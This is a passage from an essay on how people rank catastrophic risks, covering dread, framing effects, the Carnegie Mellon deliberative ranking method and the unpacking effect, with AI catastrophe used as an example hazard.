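Dread seems to matter for some hazards. A study that asked about nuclear accidents found that people especially wanted to avoid large death tolls, while a similar study of road accidents found that they cared more about how often accidents happened. Wording matters too. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain rather than gamble on saving everyone. When other people read the same options described in terms of deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

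So the studies don't show that people generally give extra weight to deaths that happen together. But the choices were imaginary, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so the studies are weak evidence about extinction. Someone who would rather prevent thirty small train accidents than one large one could still think human extinction is uniquely bad.

Sunstein doesn't simply count expected deaths either. Rheinberger and Treich quote his example of three environmental problems: a one in a million chance that 200 million Americans will die, a 50 per cent chance that 400 will die, and the certainty that 200 will die. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein would deal with the threat to 200 million people first, because losing about two thirds of the population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Someone who felt no dread could accept that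 judgement, because it is about consequences. Sunstein feared that in practice the threat to 200 million would often come last.

### Ranking hazards with less help from vivid images

Warning Lichtenstein and colleagues' students about availability didn't help them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried changing the information people start with and the steps they follow. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes their procedure. Experts first decide which hazards to compare and which qualities matter, such as the number of deaths and how well scientists understand the danger. They then describe every hazard on a summary sheet with the same layout, so a hazard doesn't get more space because it makes a better story.

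Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards by overall impression. They also say how important each quality is, and the researchers calculate the ranking that those answers imply. Someone who put a hazard near the top by impression may find it near the bottom of the calculated ranking, and has to think about why. After discussing the hazards in a group, participants can privately revise their rankings.

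Florig and colleagues designed a trial with 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues ran it with 218 risk managers and reported the results in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001). The rankings by impression matched the calculated ones reasonably well, and different groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which qualities mattered most. Participants were satisfied with the process. But for a set of risks with high variance, there was less agreement between people and between the two types of ranking.

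That exception matters for catastrophes because their outcomes vary enormously. In 2012, 26 members of the public used the procedure to rank ten dangers to the United States, including hurricanes, pandemic flu and cyberattacks. They worked in three groups, which ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion first, third and sixth. Although they had all read the same sheet, some participants thought such an explosion was unlikely because no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought it was bound to happen eventually because weapons keep advancing.

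A group can agree on a mistaken ranking, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) provides a more direct test by comparing rankings from the procedure with those from a nationally representative survey. The procedure's rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers the whole procedure, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the equal sheets and how much from several hours of careful thought.

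Judging probability and severity separately, as officials already do for national risk registers, should also help. Someone who has given every frightening hazard the same probability can see that on the page and may recognize it as probability neglect. But vivid images will still have some influence, since they can raise the probability estimate too.

Anyone who lists the ways one hazard could cause a disaster should do the same for the others, because of the unpacking effect. Suppose someone gives AI a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and pandemics a 3 per cent chance. Asked about four ways AI could do it, they give each 1 per cent, which raises AI's total to 4 per cent and puts it ahead. If they then divide up pandemics as well, that total may also rise and put pandemics back in first place. The new totals aren't necessarily more accurate, but AI no longer has an advantage just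 because it was the only hazard divided up.

Equal treatment is harder to achieve for AI, because much of a sheet about AI catastrophe would have to consist of arguments and scenarios. Scenarios detailed enough to match a sheet about flu could bring back the vividness that the sheets were meant to remove. If the sheet left scenarios out, participants might imagine ones from films instead.

One solution would be to give participants a low, a middle and a high estimate for every hazard, with the main reason for each, and ask them to rank the hazards once with each set. If AI ranked last with the low estimates and first with the high ones, its place would depend mainly on which estimate was right, and participants could discuss that. If AI ranked the same all three times, they could discuss whether dread, fairness or something else about it was keeping it there.
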